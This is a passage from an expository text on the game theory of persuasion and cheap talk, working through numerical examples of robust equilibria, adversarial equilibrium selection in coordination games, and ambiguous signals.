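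No equilibrium gives her more, because at least one message must leave the minister thinking that state B is no more likely than A, and her payoff is at most 3 whenever he believes that. With commitment she could use the same messages and get about 3.83, because he would break the tie in her favour and always adopt policy B after "B".

### The quasiconcave envelope

Let v̂(μ) again be the most the sender can expect when the receiver acts on belief μ. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that her best cheap-talk payoff is the height at the prior of the quasiconcave envelope of v̂. This is the smallest function that is nowhere below v̂ and that, between any two points, never drops below the lower of them. With two states it equals

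min{ max over μ ≤ μ₀ of v̂(μ), max over μ ≥ μ₀ of v̂(μ) }.

To draw the quasiconcave envelope, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, advise: "Fill up all valleys and look at the skyline." A sender with commitment can join two points on the curve with a straight line of any slope, which gives the concave envelope. In cheap talk she can use only flat lines, because all the messages she sends must give her the same payoff.

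The proof starts from a signal whose every message gives the sender a payoff of at least s, where s exceeds her payoff from silence. For the adviser, full disclosure is such a signal, with s = 3. We then move each posterior in a straight line towards the prior, as far as possible without letting the payoff fall below s. At each new posterior, the receiver has a best response that gives the sender exactly s, since he can randomise wherever v̂ jumps. The sender can choose the probabilities of the new posteriors so that they still average to the prior. In the example, the posterior after "B" moves from 1 back to 0.6. Making her most profitable messages less informative therefore makes the sender credible, because all her messages now give her the same payoff.

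Lipnowski and Ravid also show that several rounds of conversation cannot raise this maximum. With finitely many states and actions, commitment would strictly help the sender at almost every prior, unless cheap talk already earns her the highest payoff she could get under any receiver belief.

### Why refinements cannot choose an equilibrium

The equilibrium that gives the adviser 3 is one of many. There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which her messages have nothing to do with the state and the minister ignores them. She can also get a payoff in between, such as 2. In that equilibrium, her messages leave his probability of state B at either 0.4 or 0.6. At 0.4 he adopts policy A half the time, at 0.6 he adopts policy B a third of the time, and otherwise he does nothing. Lipnowski and Ravid show that the sender's equilibrium payoffs always form an interval, which here runs from 1 to 3.

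In games where messages are costly, economists often narrow down the equilibria by looking at messages that nobody sends. The intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps considers the states in which the sender could possibly gain from such a message. The equilibrium fails if the sender would be sure to gain in at least one of these states once the receiver believed that the state was among them. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, notes that such criteria have no selective power in cheap talk. Messages cost nothing, so the sender can use every unused message as a synonym for one she already sends, which leaves the outcome unchanged and no message unexpected.

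Joseph Farrell designed a criterion specifically for cheap talk in 1993. The sender can invent a new statement, such as "the state is one of these three", which is credible if she would want the receiver to believe it in exactly those states. Steg and colleagues point out that the criterion hardly helps here. A sender who doesn't care about the state wants the same thing in every state, so the only statement that could be credible is that the state might be anything. At most, the criterion removes equilibria that leave her worse off than silence.

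Zeng suggests comparing whole equilibria instead. Equilibrium A beats equilibrium B if the senders who prefer B would abandon it, one after another, once the rest had switched to A. A sender who doesn't care about the state ranks any two equilibria the same way in every state, so this criterion selects the one she likes best, which gives the adviser a payoff of 3. But the criterion assumes that the minister hears from nobody else.

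### A minister with a clue of his own

Arieli and colleagues let the receiver see a private clue about the state. The sender can't see it, and it is independent of her message once the state is fixed. A rule F gives the probability of each clue in each state, and v\*(F) is the sender's best equilibrium payoff when the clue follows that rule. Her guarantee is

lim as δ → 0 of ( inf over F in F_δ of v\*(F) ),

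where F_δ contains every rule whose clues would move someone who starts at 1/2 by at most δ.

Here Nature picks the rule first, both players know it, and they then play the equilibrium that is best for the sender. In Hu and Weng's model, the sender had to choose a single signal for all kinds of private information. The test here is more lenient, so a sender's mistake about the receiver's sources cannot explain why a payoff fails it.

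The adviser's payoff of 3 passes. Suppose the clue points to the true state with probability q, a little above 1/2. She still says "B" whenever the state is B. In state A she says "B" just often enough that the minister, if he hears "B" and his clue points to A, gives state B a probability of exactly 0.6. He then randomises, and she gets x on average. If his clue points to B, he is more confident than that, so he adopts policy B and she gets 4. In state A, she is indifferent between her messages if

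qx + 4(1 − q) = 3.

With q = 0.6, x is 7/3. In state B she gets 0.4 × 7/3 + 0.6 × 4, about 3.33, from saying "B" and 3 from saying "A", so she always says "B" in that state. Her average payoff is about 3.17. The minister's information has helped her. This could not happen if she could commit, because she could then supply the same information herself. As q falls towards 1/2, her payoff returns to 3, and Arieli and colleagues prove that it approaches 3 for any clue that becomes uninformative.

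### One more policy

In their second example, the minister has a fourth option, a strict version of policy A, which gives the adviser 0. He prefers it only if he gives state A a probability of at least 0.8. If he receives no clue, the adviser can still get 3, for example with the messages "probably A" and "probably B", which leave his probability of state B at 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. If he receives a symmetric clue of the kind just described, however weak, she can no longer get close to 3.

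In the first example, the message "A" revealed the state. The adviser randomised only in state A, so she had to be indifferent between the messages only in that state. Now a message that revealed state A would lead to the strict policy and give her a payoff of zero. Both messages must leave some doubt about the state, so she has to send each of them with positive probability in both states and be indifferent between them in both.

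Without a clue, these two conditions are the same, because her payoff doesn't depend on the state. With a clue they differ, because the state affects which clue the minister is likely to see. Let a₀ and a₁ be her average payoffs from "probably A" when his clue points to A and to B, and let b₀ and b₁ be her payoffs from "probably B". She is indifferent in both states if

- in state A, q a₀ + (1 − q) a₁ = q b₀ + (1 − q) b₁
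- in state B, (1 − q) a₀ + q a₁ = (1 − q) b₀ + q b₁.

Unless q = 1/2, both hold only if a₀ = b₀ and a₁ = b₁, which means that the two messages must yield the same payoff after each clue.

A payoff near 3 cannot satisfy this. The message "Probably A" gives the adviser about 3 only if the minister nearly always adopts policy A after hearing it, whichever clue he has seen. "Probably B" would then also have to give the adviser about 3 after each clue. That requires the minister to randomise between policy B and doing nothing, which he does only when his belief is exactly 0.6. But the two clues leave him with different beliefs, so his belief can be 0.6 after only one of them. After the other, the adviser gets 1 or 4.

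She can still influence him in another equilibrium:

| | His clue points to A | His clue points to B |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably A" | Belief 0.2. Strict policy with probability 2/3, otherwise policy A. She gets 1 | Belief just above 0.2. Policy A. She gets 3 |
| "Probably B" | Belief just below 0.6. He does nothing. She gets 1 | Belief 0.6. Policy B with probability 2/3, otherwise nothing. She gets 3 |

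Her payoff depends on the clue and not on what she says, so she is indifferent in both states. Each clue is equally likely, so she earns 2 on average.

This payoff of 2 depends on the clue being symmetric. Nature can instead choose a clue that almost always points weakly to A and rarely points to B. If it points to B once in a hundred cases, she earns 1.02. As that frequency approaches zero, her guarantee falls to 1, no more than she gets from silence.

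The clue causes this problem only because it carries information about the state. Lipnowski and Ravid show that their results still hold when the receiver's private information is independent of the state. In one of their examples, a seller tells a buyer which of several products is best, and only the buyer knows how good his outside option is. Since his outside option is unrelated to the products, the seller's chance of a sale after any given message is the same in every state.

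### Which equilibria survive

The general theorem covers games with two states and finitely many actions. It assumes that the sender is never indifferent between two actions and that the prior is not a belief at which the receiver's best action changes. The sender's best equilibrium payoff survives if and only if she can get it by staying silent or her best equilibrium sometimes reveals one of the states completely.

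We can often check this from the shape of v̂. If the sender's payoff only falls and then rises as the receiver becomes more convinced of state B, as in the first example, her best payoff survives. It also survives if her payoff only rises and then falls, because silence or a revealing message is enough. The theorem's condition fails in the second example, where her payoff rises from 0 to 3, falls to 1 and then rises to 4.

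Arieli and colleagues also work out which sets of actions the receiver can take in an equilibrium that survives every sufficiently weak clue. They find two kinds of equilibria besides those in which he always takes the same action.

If a message reveals a state, the equilibrium uses three actions. The receiver takes one when he is certain of the state and chooses between the other two after the other message. For the equilibrium to survive his private clue, the sender must prefer whichever of those two he takes when he thinks the revealed state is less likely. Suppose we change the first example so that doing nothing gives the adviser 4 and policy B gives her 1. Without a clue, there is still an equilibrium in which "A" reveals state A and both messages give her 3. With a clue, the minister adopts policy B more often when the state is B, so saying "B" gives her less in that state. The equilibrium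 requires her to always say "B" there, but she says "A" instead, so it collapses. Silence would give her 4, more than the 3 she got in this equilibrium without the clue.

If both messages leave doubt, the equilibrium uses four actions, because the receiver must be close to switching between two actions after each message. The sender's payoff must rise at both switches or fall at both, so that a clue pointing to state B moves her payoff in the same direction whichever message she sent. The two ranges of payoffs must also overlap without either containing the other. The second example meets these conditions, since her payoff rises from 0 to 3 at a belief of 0.2 and from 1 to 4 at a belief of 0.6. The first example has only three actions, so it has no equilibrium of this kind, and payoffs strictly between 1 and 3 can no longer arise in equilibrium.

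### A game that gives the guarantee

When the clue takes only two values, each surviving four-action equilibrium gives the sender one payoff for each clue. Arieli and colleagues put these payoffs in a matrix, with a row for each equilibrium and a column for each clue, and treat it as a zero-sum game in which the sender picks a row and Nature picks how often each clue occurs. The sender's guarantee is the highest of the value of this game, her payoff from silence, and the best payoff from a surviving equilibrium that reveals a state.

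Their third example adds a strict version of policy B, which the minister prefers if he gives state B a probability of at least 0.8. Let it pay the adviser 2. There are now two four-action equilibria:

| Beliefs where he switches | His clue points to A | His clue points to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 3 | 2 |

Nature does best by making the clue point to A a third of the time. Both rows then give the adviser 7/3, or about 2.33, so the adviser can guarantee that much against clues with two values. If the clue can take more values, the receiver's chance of each action may differ from message to message, and the matrix may no longer give the exact guarantee. For that case, Arieli and colleagues prove only that the guarantee is between 2 and 7/3, but they conjecture that it still equals the value of the matrix game.

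The new policy gives the adviser a lower payoff than the one it partly replaces, yet it raises her guarantee from 1 to at least 2. Before, a message that revealed state B would have given her 4, so she would always have sent it. Now it gives her 2. Her other message can leave the minister indifferent between policy A and doing nothing, which also gives her 2 on average, and she has to be indifferent between the two messages only in state B.

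### Why commitment protects the sender

In the second example, an adviser with commitment would move the minister's belief to either 0.2 or 0.6 and earn 3.75. A weak clue would reduce her payoff only slightly, because she could leave a small margin, as Hu and Weng's sender does.

Without commitment, the sender can't leave a margin. If the minister strictly preferred policy B after hearing "probably B", he would always adopt it, so she would say "probably B" in every state. She needs him to be indifferent because only then will he choose at random, and his random choice makes her messages equally good for her.

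### Doubt about the adviser's motives

So far, the minister has known exactly what the adviser wants. In 2021, Christopher Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics dropped this assumption in a model of cheap talk about a state with several dimensions. Steg and colleagues report that no informative equilibrium in that model survives even slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences, although those preferences still don't depend on the state. Barton's *Robust Communication* (2025) extends the result to games with finitely many states and actions.

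In the first example, suppose policy B is worth slightly more or slightly less than 4 to the adviser, and only she knows which. If it is worth 4.01, saying "B" is worth about 3.007 to her and saying "A" is worth 3, so she says "B" in both states. If it is worth 3.99, she says "A" in both states. Her message reflects her taste and tells the minister nothing about the state. If he randomises differently, he changes which tastes lead her to say "B", but for almost every taste she still says the same thing in both states. The payoff of 3 therefore does not survive her private taste, although it survived any weak clue the minister had.

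Mixed equilibria usually survive this kind of uncertainty. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences in taste can generally take the place of deliberate randomisation. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) explains why Harsanyi's argument fails here. A sender who doesn't care about the state can replace any informative plan with one that sends each message just as often but regardless of the state. She earns as much either way, so she never strictly prefers to be informative.

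The collapse depends on very small gains. An adviser who values policy B at 4.01 gains less than 0.01 by always saying "B", and a slight dislike of misleading the minister could outweigh that gain, so it matters what happens when the adviser's payoff depends a little on the state.

Steg and colleagues study this case with two states and a receiver who knows the sender's payoffs. They call an equilibrium robust if, arbitrarily close to the original payoffs, there is a region of slightly state-dependent payoffs under which a nearly identical equilibrium exists. They prove that some robust equilibrium always gives the sender her best payoff, so the payoff of 3 survives even in the second example.

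It survives there only with the right messages. If they leave the minister at 0.3 or 0.6, he randomises after one message only, and one probability cannot make her indifferent in both states. If they leave him at 0.2 or 0.6, he can randomise after both, which gives two probabilities for two conditions. In general, Steg and colleagues show that an equilibrium with two messages that pays more than silence is robust in exactly three cases:

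- the messages reveal both states
- one message reveals a state, and the receiver has at least three best actions across the two messages
- he has at least four best actions across the two messages.

The region of payoffs can be narrow. Suppose the adviser gets slightly more from policy B in state B than in state A. She can still get close to 3 if her payoff from policy A is also higher in state B, by just under two-thirds as much. If only her payoff from policy B changes, no equilibrium gives her close to 3. Steg and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which requires an equilibrium to survive every sufficiently small change in the sender's payoffs. The equilibria that pass give her only payoffs she could also get by babbling.

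Barton's test is stricter than the robustness of Steg and colleagues but less strict than requiring an equilibrium to survive every small change. It fixes a range of ways in which the sender's payoff may depend on the state, adds slight private differences in taste, shrinks both together, and requires the equilibrium to survive throughout that range. If a line joins each state to every message the sender uses in it, the equilibrium passes for some range if and only if the lines form no closed loop. With two states, a loop appears when she uses the same two messages in both, so the 3 in the first example passes and the 3 in the second fails.

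Whether the equilibrium survives also depends on whether the adviser prefers a policy that matches the state or one that doesn't. In the first example, suppose she gets an extra 0.1 whenever the policy matches the state. In state A, saying "A" now gives her 3.1, and saying "B" gives her the same if the minister adopts policy B with probability 0.7 after hearing "B". In state B, saying "B" gives her 3.17 and saying "A" gives her 3, so she still says "B". If she instead gets the extra 0.1 when the policy doesn't match the state, "B" gives her less than "A" in state B, and the equilibrium fails.

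With more than two states, a sender's sympathy for the receiver can prevent communication altogether. In an example from Barton, a salesperson offers products of increasing quality, and persuasion works only if the customer risks an expensive mistake. A salesperson who cares slightly about the customer won't expose him to that risk, so only the babbling equilibrium survives, and both are worse off.

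The verdicts on the two main examples are as follows:

| Change to the model | 3 in the first example | Payoffs between 1 and 3 in the first example | 3 in the second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver may have any weak clue | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| The sender has private tastes unrelated to the state | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The sender's payoff depends slightly on the state, in a way the receiver knows | Survives | Lost | Survives |
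| The same, over a fixed range of ways and with slight private tastes | Survives | Lost | Lost |

Only the first row is a worst-case result, because it counts a payoff only if the sender can approach it whichever weak clue Nature picks. The others are perturbation results, and they differ in how many perturbations an equilibrium has to survive. The result on private tastes is the harshest, because every continuous distribution of tastes destroys communication. The robustness notion of Steg and colleagues is the mildest, because it requires only that a suitable region of nearby payoffs exist. Their result shows that the sender's best payoff does not depend on one exact payoff function, but applying it to a particular minister and adviser would still require knowing whether the adviser's payoffs lie in that region.

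## Many receivers who may coordinate against the sender

When a single judge is indifferent between two verdicts, the prosecutor can usually tip the judge towards conviction by labelling slightly fewer innocent defendants "guilty". A sender who faces several receivers often has no such remedy. Each receiver's best action may depend on what he expects the others to do, so the same information can support several very different equilibria. For example, bank depositors have good reason to leave their money in if they expect everyone else to do so, and to withdraw it if they expect a run.

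In the standard model, the sender picks both the signal and the equilibrium. Under adversarial selection, she judges each signal by the equilibrium that is worst for her. She may then worry about both what else the receivers will learn and how they will play given what they know. Dworczak and Pavan combine the two worries, while related papers assume that she knows the receivers' other information and worries only about how they will play.

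### An attack on a currency

Dworczak and Pavan study a game of regime change, retold here with a central bank defending a currency peg. Each of many speculators either attacks the peg or stays out. The peg has strength ω and falls if the share of speculators who attack is at least ω. A speculator who attacks gains 1 if the peg falls and loses 1 if it holds, and one who stays out gets 0. The bank wants as few attackers as possible, and everything it discloses is public.

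A peg with a strength of 0 or less is doomed, because it falls even if nobody attacks. A peg with a strength above 1 is secure, because it holds even if everyone attacks. Attacking a peg in between is profitable only if enough others attack too. Suppose that 60 percent of pegs are doomed, 20 percent are secure, and 20 percent are vulnerable, with a strength of 1/2.

The bank conjectures that speculators get no other information and stay out whenever that is an equilibrium. A speculator who expects nobody else to attack gains from attacking only if the peg is doomed, so the bank only has to convince him that the probability of this is at most 1/2. It announces that the peg is doomed in a third of the cases where it is, and says nothing in all other cases. When the bank is silent, the peg is doomed with probability 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, so nobody attacks. The bank therefore avoids an attack in 80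 percent of cases.

But silence also supports a second equilibrium. If each speculator expects the others to attack, they all expect the peg to fall unless it is secure. The probability that it is secure is only 1/4, so they all attack. The guarantee is therefore 0, even if the speculators have no other information. To rule out the attack with public messages, the bank has to convince speculators that the peg is more likely than not to be secure. It can do this by pooling the secure pegs with slightly fewer doomed ones, which avoids an attack in just under 40 percent of cases.

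This signal fails once other news may reach the speculators. If a newspaper identifies a few of the secure pegs, the remaining ones no longer outnumber the doomed pegs in their group, and the speculators may attack all of these pegs. Under the separation theorem, the bank must therefore separate pegs with a strength above 1 from all the others. The bank's guarantee is then 20 percent, the share of secure pegs.

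The bank should still withhold some information. In the worst case, speculators attack every peg that is not secure, whether or not they can tell the doomed ones from the vulnerable ones, so the bank loses nothing by mixing the two groups. In the robust solution, the bank identifies all the secure pegs and two-thirds of the doomed ones, and says nothing about the rest. When it says nothing, there is again an even chance that the peg is doomed. If the conjecture is right, the bank avoids an attack in 60 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent under full disclosure.

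### Two judges who hear different witnesses

Everyone hears the same news in the currency example, but Dworczak and Pavan's other example with several receivers isolates what happens when they may hear different news. The prosecutor from the sentencing example now faces two judges. Conviction requires both their votes, and the defendant serves the shorter of the two proposed sentences. Each judge cares only about making the right recommendation himself, so he has no reason to guess what the other will do.

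If both judges always receive the same further news, they always agree, and the prosecutor's robust solution is to reveal innocence and pool the two crimes, as with one judge. Now suppose the judges may question different witnesses in private, and a message leaves the two crimes equally likely. Nature tells the first judge which crime was committed and gives the second a hint that is right with probability 2/3 for either crime.

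When the crime is a misdemeanour, the first judge proposes 2 years, and the defendant serves 2. When it is a felony, the first judge proposes 10 years, but the second proposes 10 only if his hint is right. If the hint is wrong, he puts the probability of a felony at 1/3 and proposes 2 + 2 × 1/3 × 8, about 7.3 years. The average sentence for a felony is therefore about 9.1 years, and the average over both crimes is about 5.6. It would have been 6 if the prosecutor had revealed the crime.

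The prosecutor therefore has to separate the two crimes. If her message leaves both possible but not equally likely, Nature can first release public news that sometimes makes them equally likely and otherwise reveals the crime, and then give the judges different information. She still has to separate innocence from guilt for the same reason as before, so full disclosure is the only robust solution.

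If the judges have to share everything they learn before voting, the second judge also knows the crime, so pooling is safe again. A prosecutor who is sure the judges will talk to each other therefore reveals less than one who thinks they may not.

When Nature can inform receivers privately, the sender can treat outside information and the choice of equilibrium as a single danger. Dworczak and Pavan do this with Bayes correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. A mediator, who may know something about the state, privately recommends an action to each player. A pattern of states and actions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every player is willing to follow the recommendation he receives. The worst such pattern covers everything that Nature could achieve through private news and coordination together. Finding it can be hard, but the prosecutor needs only one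 pattern that gives her less than disclosure, like the one with the unreliable hint, to show that she must separate the crimes.

### Using private messages to remove the bad equilibrium

A sender who worries only about how the receivers will play can use private information to her advantage. Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva (2020) solve an example with two identical players and two states. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) gives the players different costs and develops a general theory.

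In their example, Anna and Ben decide at the same time whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Investing costs Anna 7 and Ben 8. Each investor gets back 9 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, plus 3 in either state if the other also invests. The sender wants as many people as possible to invest.

If the sender can choose the equilibrium, she tells Anna nothing and advises Ben to invest in every good case and four out of five bad ones. Anna always invests and Ben follows the advice, so 1.9 people invest on average. But if Anna expects Ben never to invest, her expected return is 4.5, less than her cost of 7. Anna then stays out and so does Ben, so the signal guarantees no investment.

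With public messages alone, the sender has to make investing worthwhile for Anna even if Ben stays out, which requires a probability of at least 7/9 that the state is good. The sender can send the encouraging message in every good case and in two of every seven bad cases, which guarantees just under 1.29 investors on average.

Private messages raise the guarantee to just under 1.5. Suppose the sender encourages investment in every good case and half the bad ones, so that the state is good with probability 2/3 when it does. An encouraged investor who expects to invest alone then gets an average return of 6, which leaves Anna 1 short of breaking even and Ben 2 short. The bonus of 3 for investing together equals the sum of these shortfalls, and the sender can in effect split it by putting Anna and Ben in a random order, with Anna ahead two times out of three. If each counts on the other only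 when the other is ahead, Anna expects a bonus of 1 and Ben a bonus of 2, so both break even. If the sender encourages investment in slightly fewer bad cases, both strictly gain.

Morris and colleagues call this condition sequential obedience. Each player must be willing to follow a recommendation to invest even if he believes that only the players ahead of him in the sequence will do so. Under ordinary obedience, he can assume that everyone follows their recommendations.

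The sender gets Anna and Ben to reason in this way by giving them numbers. She draws a number from a very wide range, gives it to one of them, and gives the next number up to the other. Neither is told who has the lower number. In a small share of the cases where the state is good, she instead gives both of them a 1, and she makes this much more likely than only one of them getting a 1. Someone who sees a 1 is therefore almost sure that the state is good and invests whatever the other does. Someone who sees a 2 knows that the other has a 1 or a 3, and the chance that the other has a 1, and so will invest, is enough to make him invest too. The same argument applies to 3 and every higher number, so staying out is no longer an equilibrium for anyone with a number. In the remaining cases, the sender tells both of them that the state is bad.

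The general theorem covers two-action games where each player gains more from investing when others invest too, and where investing is best for each player whatever the others do in at least one state. Except in some borderline cases, a signal exists that makes an outcome the worst equilibrium exactly when the outcome satisfies both ordinary and sequential obedience. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) uses the same idea and adds a matching condition for players whom the sender asks not to cooperate.

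Planning for the worst equilibrium also changes who invests. If the players choose the equilibrium the sender prefers, the sender can use Anna's lower cost to get her to invest alone in some bad cases. If the sender has to plan for the worst equilibrium, Anna and Ben either both invest or both stay out. Morris and colleagues prove that this perfect coordination is optimal in a broad class of games, if the players' payoffs are not too different and the sender does not strongly prefer that only some of them act. If Anna and Ben both had costs of 7.5, a sender who could choose the equilibrium would say nothing and get both to invest every time, but the guarantee would still be just under 1.5.

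Private messages help the sender only if Anna and Ben keep them private. Morris and colleagues show that if the players may share information in whatever way is worst for the sender, she can do no better than with a public signal, so her guarantee falls back to 1.29. The prosecutor with two judges, by contrast, preferred that they share, because their private information came from Nature and not from her.

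### Slightly exaggerating the regime's strength

The central bank can use the same method if the law lets it tell different speculators different things and they hear nothing from anyone else. It includes all the secure and vulnerable pegs and slightly under a third of the doomed ones, so that each type makes up about a third of the group. Each speculator reasons as if only those ahead of him in a random queue will stay out. He therefore expects a vulnerable peg to fall if he is in the front half of the queue. He puts the probability that the peg falls at just under 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, so he stays out. The bank avoids an attack in almost 60 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent under favourable play and 40 percent with public messages.

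In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Li, Song and Zhao (2022) work out a signal of this kind for a regime whose strength can take a continuum of values. The sender wants the regime to survive as often as possible and sorts its possible strengths into tiers. If the regime is invincible, everyone gets the first message. If it is in the next tier down, some people get the first message and the rest get the second. In the tier below that, some get the second message and the rest get the third, and so on. For the weakest regimes, the sender uses a message that identifies them.

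People who get the first message don't attack, because the regime may well be invincible. Too few people are then left to overthrow a regime in the second tier, so it is effectively invincible and can protect the third tier in the same way. Each person hears either the truth or a slight exaggeration. Everyone attacks if the regime is weaker than some cutoff, and nobody attacks if it is stronger.

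Private messages can save far more regimes than public ones. Suppose that attacking costs c, a successful attack pays 1, and strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with hardly any above 1. Public messages then save almost no regimes, because there are almost no invincible ones to imitate. With private messages, the cutoff is 1 − 2c by the formula of Morris and colleagues, so 60 percent of regimes survive if c is 0.3, and all of them survive if c is 1/2 or more. Li and colleagues note that when every regime survives, the sender does not need to commit in advance, because she would never want to change the signal after learning the state.

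Other private signals do equally well if the number of messages is unlimited. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that with many identical players, the sender need only give each a simple noisy reading of the state, as in global games. If the sender has only a few messages, the tiers of Li and colleagues are the unique optimum.

### Investors with information of their own

Bank regulators usually have to publish stress test results to everyone at once. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies this case when each investor also has private information about the bank's health. The bank defaults if too few investors fund it, and how many it needs depends on its health. Unlike the sender in Dworczak and Pavan's model, the regulator knows how the investors' information is distributed, but it assumes that they will act in the worst way for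 the regulator that is consistent with what they know.

Perfect coordination is again optimal. After any announcement, either all investors fund the bank or none do, and each can predict what the others will do. But the regulator should keep investors unsure whether others are funding the bank because they think it would survive anyway or because they expect everyone else to fund it. Some investors then fund it because of their own information, which gives the more doubtful ones a reason to follow.

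A regulator who trusted investors to coordinate in its favour would need only two grades, pass and fail, whatever the investors knew. Under adversarial selection, two grades are still enough if the more optimistic of any two investors remains so after every announcement. If an announcement can make the less optimistic investor the more optimistic one, the regulator may save more banks by disclosing more than pass or fail.

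If the regulator values saving each bank about equally, the best test may also fail some banks that are healthier than others it passes. This makes it harder for investors to work out how healthy a passing bank is, and the regulator can pass more banks in total. Inostroza and Pavan find conditions under which a simple cutoff is best. These depend partly on how much more the regulator values saving a healthy bank than a weak one.

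### Why recommendations are not enough

All these private signals contain more information than which action to take. Under favourable play, the sender could simply recommend actions, by the revelation principle. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a sender who values each signal at some number between the worst and best payoffs it could give her in equilibrium. It shows that if this number varies continuously with the set of equilibrium payoffs, recommendations are sufficient in every game with an unknown state only if she always values a signal by its best equilibrium.

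In a simple version of his example, a manager wants two workers each to press the right button. One worker, the leader, loses 1 if he presses the wrong button, whatever the other does. The other, the follower, wants to match the leader. If the leader presses the right button, the follower gets 0 for pressing the right button and −1 for pressing the wrong one. If the leader presses the wrong button, the follower gets −2 for pressing the right button and 1 for pressing the wrong one.

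Suppose the manager tells each worker which button is right but not which of them is the leader, and each is equally likely to be the leader. A worker who expects the other to press the wrong button gets −1 on average from pressing the right one and 0 from pressing the wrong one, so both may press the wrong button. If the manager also says who the leader is, the leader presses the right button and the follower copies him, so this bad equilibrium disappears.

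This result holds only if the state is unknown. If the players already know everything that affects their payoffs, signals can only help them coordinate, and they can always ignore the signals and play any equilibrium of the original game. A sender who cares only about the worst equilibrium then loses nothing by sending only recommendations.

Adversarial selection also means that a best signal often doesn't exist. In the example with Anna and Ben, the sender can guarantee any number of investors below 1.5 but not 1.5 itself. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) shows that a sender can always get as close as she likes to the upper limit of what she can achieve with a signal that has finitely many messages. The result covers the worst equilibrium, the best one and any continuous rule for choosing among equilibria.

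### Is the worst equilibrium plausible?

Adversarial selection can seem too pessimistic. When Anna and Ben think the state is good with probability 2/3, Anna gains 2 and Ben gains 1 if both invest, and they gain nothing if neither does. If they could talk first, they would probably both invest.

*Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* (Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) uses a less extreme rule for symmetric two-player games. It assumes that the players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which each takes the action that would be best if the other were equally likely to take either action. If Anna and Ben both have costs of 7.5, they invest under this rule when the probability of the good state is at least 2/3. A public signal that encourages investment in every good case and half the bad ones then yields 1.5 investors on average. Private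 messages can almost guarantee the same number under the worst equilibrium, so in this game the milder assumption gives the sender a simpler signal but hardly any more investment.

Whether the worst equilibrium is plausible also depends on whom it hurts. It hurts Anna and Ben as well as the sender, but speculators who all attack a vulnerable peg each gain 1, and they get nothing if they stay out, so they have good reason to coordinate on the outcome the bank fears. Morris and colleagues mention contracts in which the sender's worst equilibrium is also the efficient one for the players. They also cite Russell Cooper's argument that people stick to what they did in the past until they have a compelling reason to change, which would keep Anna and Ben out if neither has invested before. Inostroza and Pavan defend the worst-case assumption on practical grounds, since officials who fear a bank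 run don't usually trust the market to play favourably.

A sender can also use the cautious signal without believing that the worst equilibrium is likely. The numbered messages leave Anna and Ben with only one equilibrium, so she doesn't need a theory of how they choose. The cautious signal yields 1.5 investors, while the riskier one yields 1.9 if they coordinate well. If it yields 0 when they don't, she should prefer it only if she thinks the probability of good coordination is above about 79 percent.

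A sender who can keep releasing information may avoid this trade-off. In *Informational Puts* (2024), players act over time and the sender releases only public information. If they start to abandon the action she prefers, she releases inconclusive news that may win them back without making them too pessimistic if it turns out badly. Because they expect her to do this, her best equilibrium becomes the only one, and she loses nothing by ruling out the others. She doesn't need to commit to releasing the news, because she would want to release it if they started to abandon the action. Anna and Ben decide only once, at the same moment, so she could not respond to them.

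## Ambiguity-averse receivers and deliberately ambiguous messages

In most of the models so far, the sender plans for the worst case and the receiver is an ordinary Bayesian. If the receiver also plans for the worst case, the sender may want to create ambiguity instead of guarding against it. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2019) gives two examples of deliberate ambiguity. Makers of brand-name drugs often stress the uncertain quality of generic competitors, and Alan Greenspan took pride in his incomprehensible sentences as chairman of the Federal Reserve.

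Some receivers face ambiguity before the sender speaks. Laclau and Renou's committee of people with different priors can also represent a single ambiguity-averse receiver with a set of priors. Afshin Nikzad's *Persuading a Pessimist* (2021) likewise concerns a receiver who maximises a guarantee. Beauchêne and colleagues instead assume that both players share a single prior, so all the ambiguity comes from the sender's messages.

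### A test with two readings

In their main example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug is worth 2 to the physician. The generic is worth 3 if it is effective and −1 if it is not. If both players believe the generic has a 0.1 probability of being ineffective, it is worth 2.6 on average, and the physician prescribes it unless he learns something that raises this probability to at least 1/4. With an ordinary signal, the company can get its own drug prescribed in at most 0.1/0.25 = 40 percent of cases.

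An ambiguous signal is a set of ordinary signals, one of which generates the message, but nobody knows which one or how likely each is. Suppose the company runs a test that turns a strip red or blue. Under the first signal, red means that the generic is ineffective and blue means that it is effective. Under the second, the meanings are reversed. The company must not pick the signal itself, because the physician could then guess the choice from the company's interests. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, suggests leaving the choice to a third party or to a draw from an Ellsberg urn.

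The physician updates his prior separately under each signal, a rule called full Bayesian updating. If the strip is red, the generic is certainly ineffective under the first signal and certainly effective under the second. A maxmin physician therefore values the generic at −1 and prescribes the brand-name drug. He does the same if the strip is blue, because the generic is then certainly ineffective under the second signal. The company sells its drug every time, and the physician gets 2 instead of the 2.6 he would get without the test.

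Even a partly known code can be enough. Suppose a ball from an urn decides what the colours mean, and the physician knows that red means "ineffective" for somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of the balls. At worst, the probability that the generic is ineffective after a red strip is

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.25,

which is just high enough for him to switch. The same is true after a blue strip.

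### How synonyms protect the sender

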